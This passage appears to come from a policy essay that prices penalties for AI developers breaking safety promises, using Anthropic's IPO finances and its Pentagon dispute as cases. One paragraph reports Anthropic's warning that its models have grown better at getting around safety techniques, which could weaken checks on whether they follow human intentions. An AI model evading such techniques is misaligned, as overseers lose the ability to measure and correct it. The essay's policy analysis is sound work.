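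These rows exclude any advantage that lasts beyond the three months. The last row includes one, assuming that the early release raises the company's market value by 1%. The company was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares were listed in November, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. All four rows assume that Anthropic loses nothing else by breaking its promise, so the smallest sufficient penalty is the gain divided by the chance of having to pay.

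| Assumption | Gain | Penalty needed at a 90% chance of enforcement | At 50% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.25 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.51 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Middle | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |
| High | $5.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $51 billion |
| 1% of market value | $15 billion | $16.7 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |

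If Anthropic lost $1 billion of profit because customers no longer trusted it, the middle penalty at a 50% chance would fall from $3.4 billion to $1.4 billion. Investors may also value caution. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its November pause, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

California's maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million per violation, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The largest fine in the AI safety laws described earlier is the European Union's, at 3% of worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so an EU fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $138 million. Even if enforcement were certain, that would be less than the lowest estimate of the gain.

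The limit will rise quickly. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the limit in 2027 will be around $1.5 billion. That would outweigh the low estimate even with a 17% chance of enforcement, but it would fall short of the middle estimate even if Anthropic were certain to pay. Any limit based on the previous year's revenue lags behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast.

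### What could a company put at stake?

Anthropic could afford a deposit large enough for the first three rows at even odds of enforcement. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, and has since raised about $81 billion more by selling shares to the public. Placing $10 billion in escrow would tie up less than 8% of the June total. If the deposit earned 4% a year and the money could have earned 15% in Anthropic's business, the company would forgo $1.1 billion a year.

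However, Anthropic has promised most of its money to others. By the start of November its purchase commitments and leases totalled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them. Those suppliers might object to a deposit, because it would put some of Anthropic's cash out of their reach if the company got into financial difficulty. Using escrow this way extends to AI the commitment bonds of Abramowicz and Ayres and the green pill of Armour and colleagues.

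The founders could instead stake their shares, which extends the older practice of holding back executives' pay. At the offering price of $83, the seven founders' shares were worth about $139 billion. Unlike a fixed sum, shares tend to gain value as the company does, so the penalty would grow with the temptation to break the promise. But the founders have already pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, so they would lose little by forfeiting that part, especially if it went to a charity. An effective stake would have to come from the remaining 20%, which was worth about $28 billion.

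Employees could stake shares too. This would give them a reason to resist a breach, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much influence employees can have. But staking shares would also give them a reason to hide a breach, since reporting it would cost every colleague money. The agreement could reduce this problem by protecting the shares of employees who report a breach, but their friends would still lose money.

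Compulsory insurance, which worked for Texas oil drillers, is another option. In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. But a policy that also covered the penalty for a broken promise would defeat the penalty's purpose. Anthropic's insurance has already proved too small to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

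A penalty paid to a rival would come closest to the sanction that Han and colleagues study, because it affects the companies' relative positions. If Anthropic had to pay OpenAI $5 billion, the financial gap between them would shift by $10 billion. Payment could be limited to rivals that had kept the same promise, which would reward restraint. A rival would still have a strong motive to make accusations, and might spend the money on racing harder. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing to delay their products.

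A public fund would be a less troublesome recipient. Han and colleagues discuss a related proposal for AI, the Windfall Clause of O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), under which companies would agree in advance to share a large part of any enormous profits with society. This would spread the benefits of winning, but it would not penalise misconduct, since a careful winner would pay as well. In the race described above, it would do little to encourage safety. At a 60% risk, halving the prize lowers the payoff of two careful developers from 51 to 26, and that of a careless developer with a careful rival from 61 to 31, so carelessness still has the higher payoff. To change a developer's choice, the fund would have to take more from a company that broke its promise.

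### Harms and gains too large for any penalty

A catastrophe would create the small oil drillers' problem on a far larger scale. If a release had a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 billion. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose no more than that, so it would have a financial reason to spend only $15 billion on prevention. Nobody would be left to collect compensation after human extinction, and insurance might not cover even a smaller catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

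Weil proposes making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If an accident that did $10 million of damage had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $20 trillion, a court could add $2 billion in damages. An enforcer can collect a penalty for breaking a promise even earlier, as soon as the company skips a safety test it promised to run. The enforcer doesn't have to wait for an accident or estimate how bad one might have been.

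Penalties also fail if winning the race is worth more than the company can pay. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Suppose breaking a promise would raise a company's chance of winning a $10 trillion market by 20 percentage points. The expected gain would be $2 trillion, and with a 50% chance of enforcement, the penalty would have to be $4 trillion to offset it. That is more than twice Anthropic's value at its listing. A company that expects to be ruined if it comes second has even less reason to worry about a fine.

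In the race studied by Han and colleagues, a developer that cheats loses the whole prize if it is slowed down enough, so the penalty grows with the prize. A real contract could imitate this. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic could instruct them in advance to stop selling any model it released without the promised test. That would remove much of the gain from skipping the test, however large it was. But the three companies earn money from those sales, which might make them too lenient, and they compete with Anthropic, which might make them too eager to enforce the rule. They also could not stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research.

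Internal use is hard for outsiders to see, so the chance of enforcement is small. If outsiders had a 5% chance of discovering a breach and a 50% chance of then collecting the penalty, the penalty would have to be $68 billion under the middle estimate. Sometimes only the company can tell whether its promise applies. In November, Anthropic told investors that, based on internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

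A company may not know that it has broken a commitment. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It also warned that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline. A large penalty for releasing a misaligned model would then give the company a reason not to check closely for misalignment. A penalty for refusing inspections would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would know at once that the company had refused.

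### When the government punishes a kept promise

A government can also penalise a company for keeping its word. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not lift its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government punished it in other ways too. Anthropic had signed the $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

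In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation was meant to keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, including contractors' work, so it threatened business beyond the original contract.

The Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation". The judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

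The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

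The original contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The dispute did not stop the company from growing, though it may have slowed its growth. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay buying its products or demand extra protection in their contracts.

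If K is what a company loses by keeping its promise because the government punishes it, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

p × F + R ≥ G + K.

In the middle estimate above, with a 50% chance of enforcement and no other losses, a K of $2 billion would raise the necessary penalty from $3.4 billion to $7.4 billion. Anthropic kept its limits on military use without any such penalty. Its leaders may simply have believed in them, but the company also risked losing employees if it gave in. It told investors that many employees had joined because of its safety mission and might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values.

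The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for stronger commitments. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would build its limits into Claude, but a company must do something close to that to make a promise its later leaders cannot break. A government may see a limit that customers can rely on as a supplier's power to switch off something the government needs. Locks built into computing hardware could raise the same objection.

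Any contract that penalises a broken promise must specify what happens if a government demands the breach. If the company has to pay even when the law compels the breach, it faces punishment whether it keeps the promise or breaks it. If any government request excuses the company, executives who regret the promise can ask a friendly official to make one. The contract could excuse the company only if it received a binding legal order, published as much of the order as the law allowed and contested the order in court. Losing a government contract would not excuse it.
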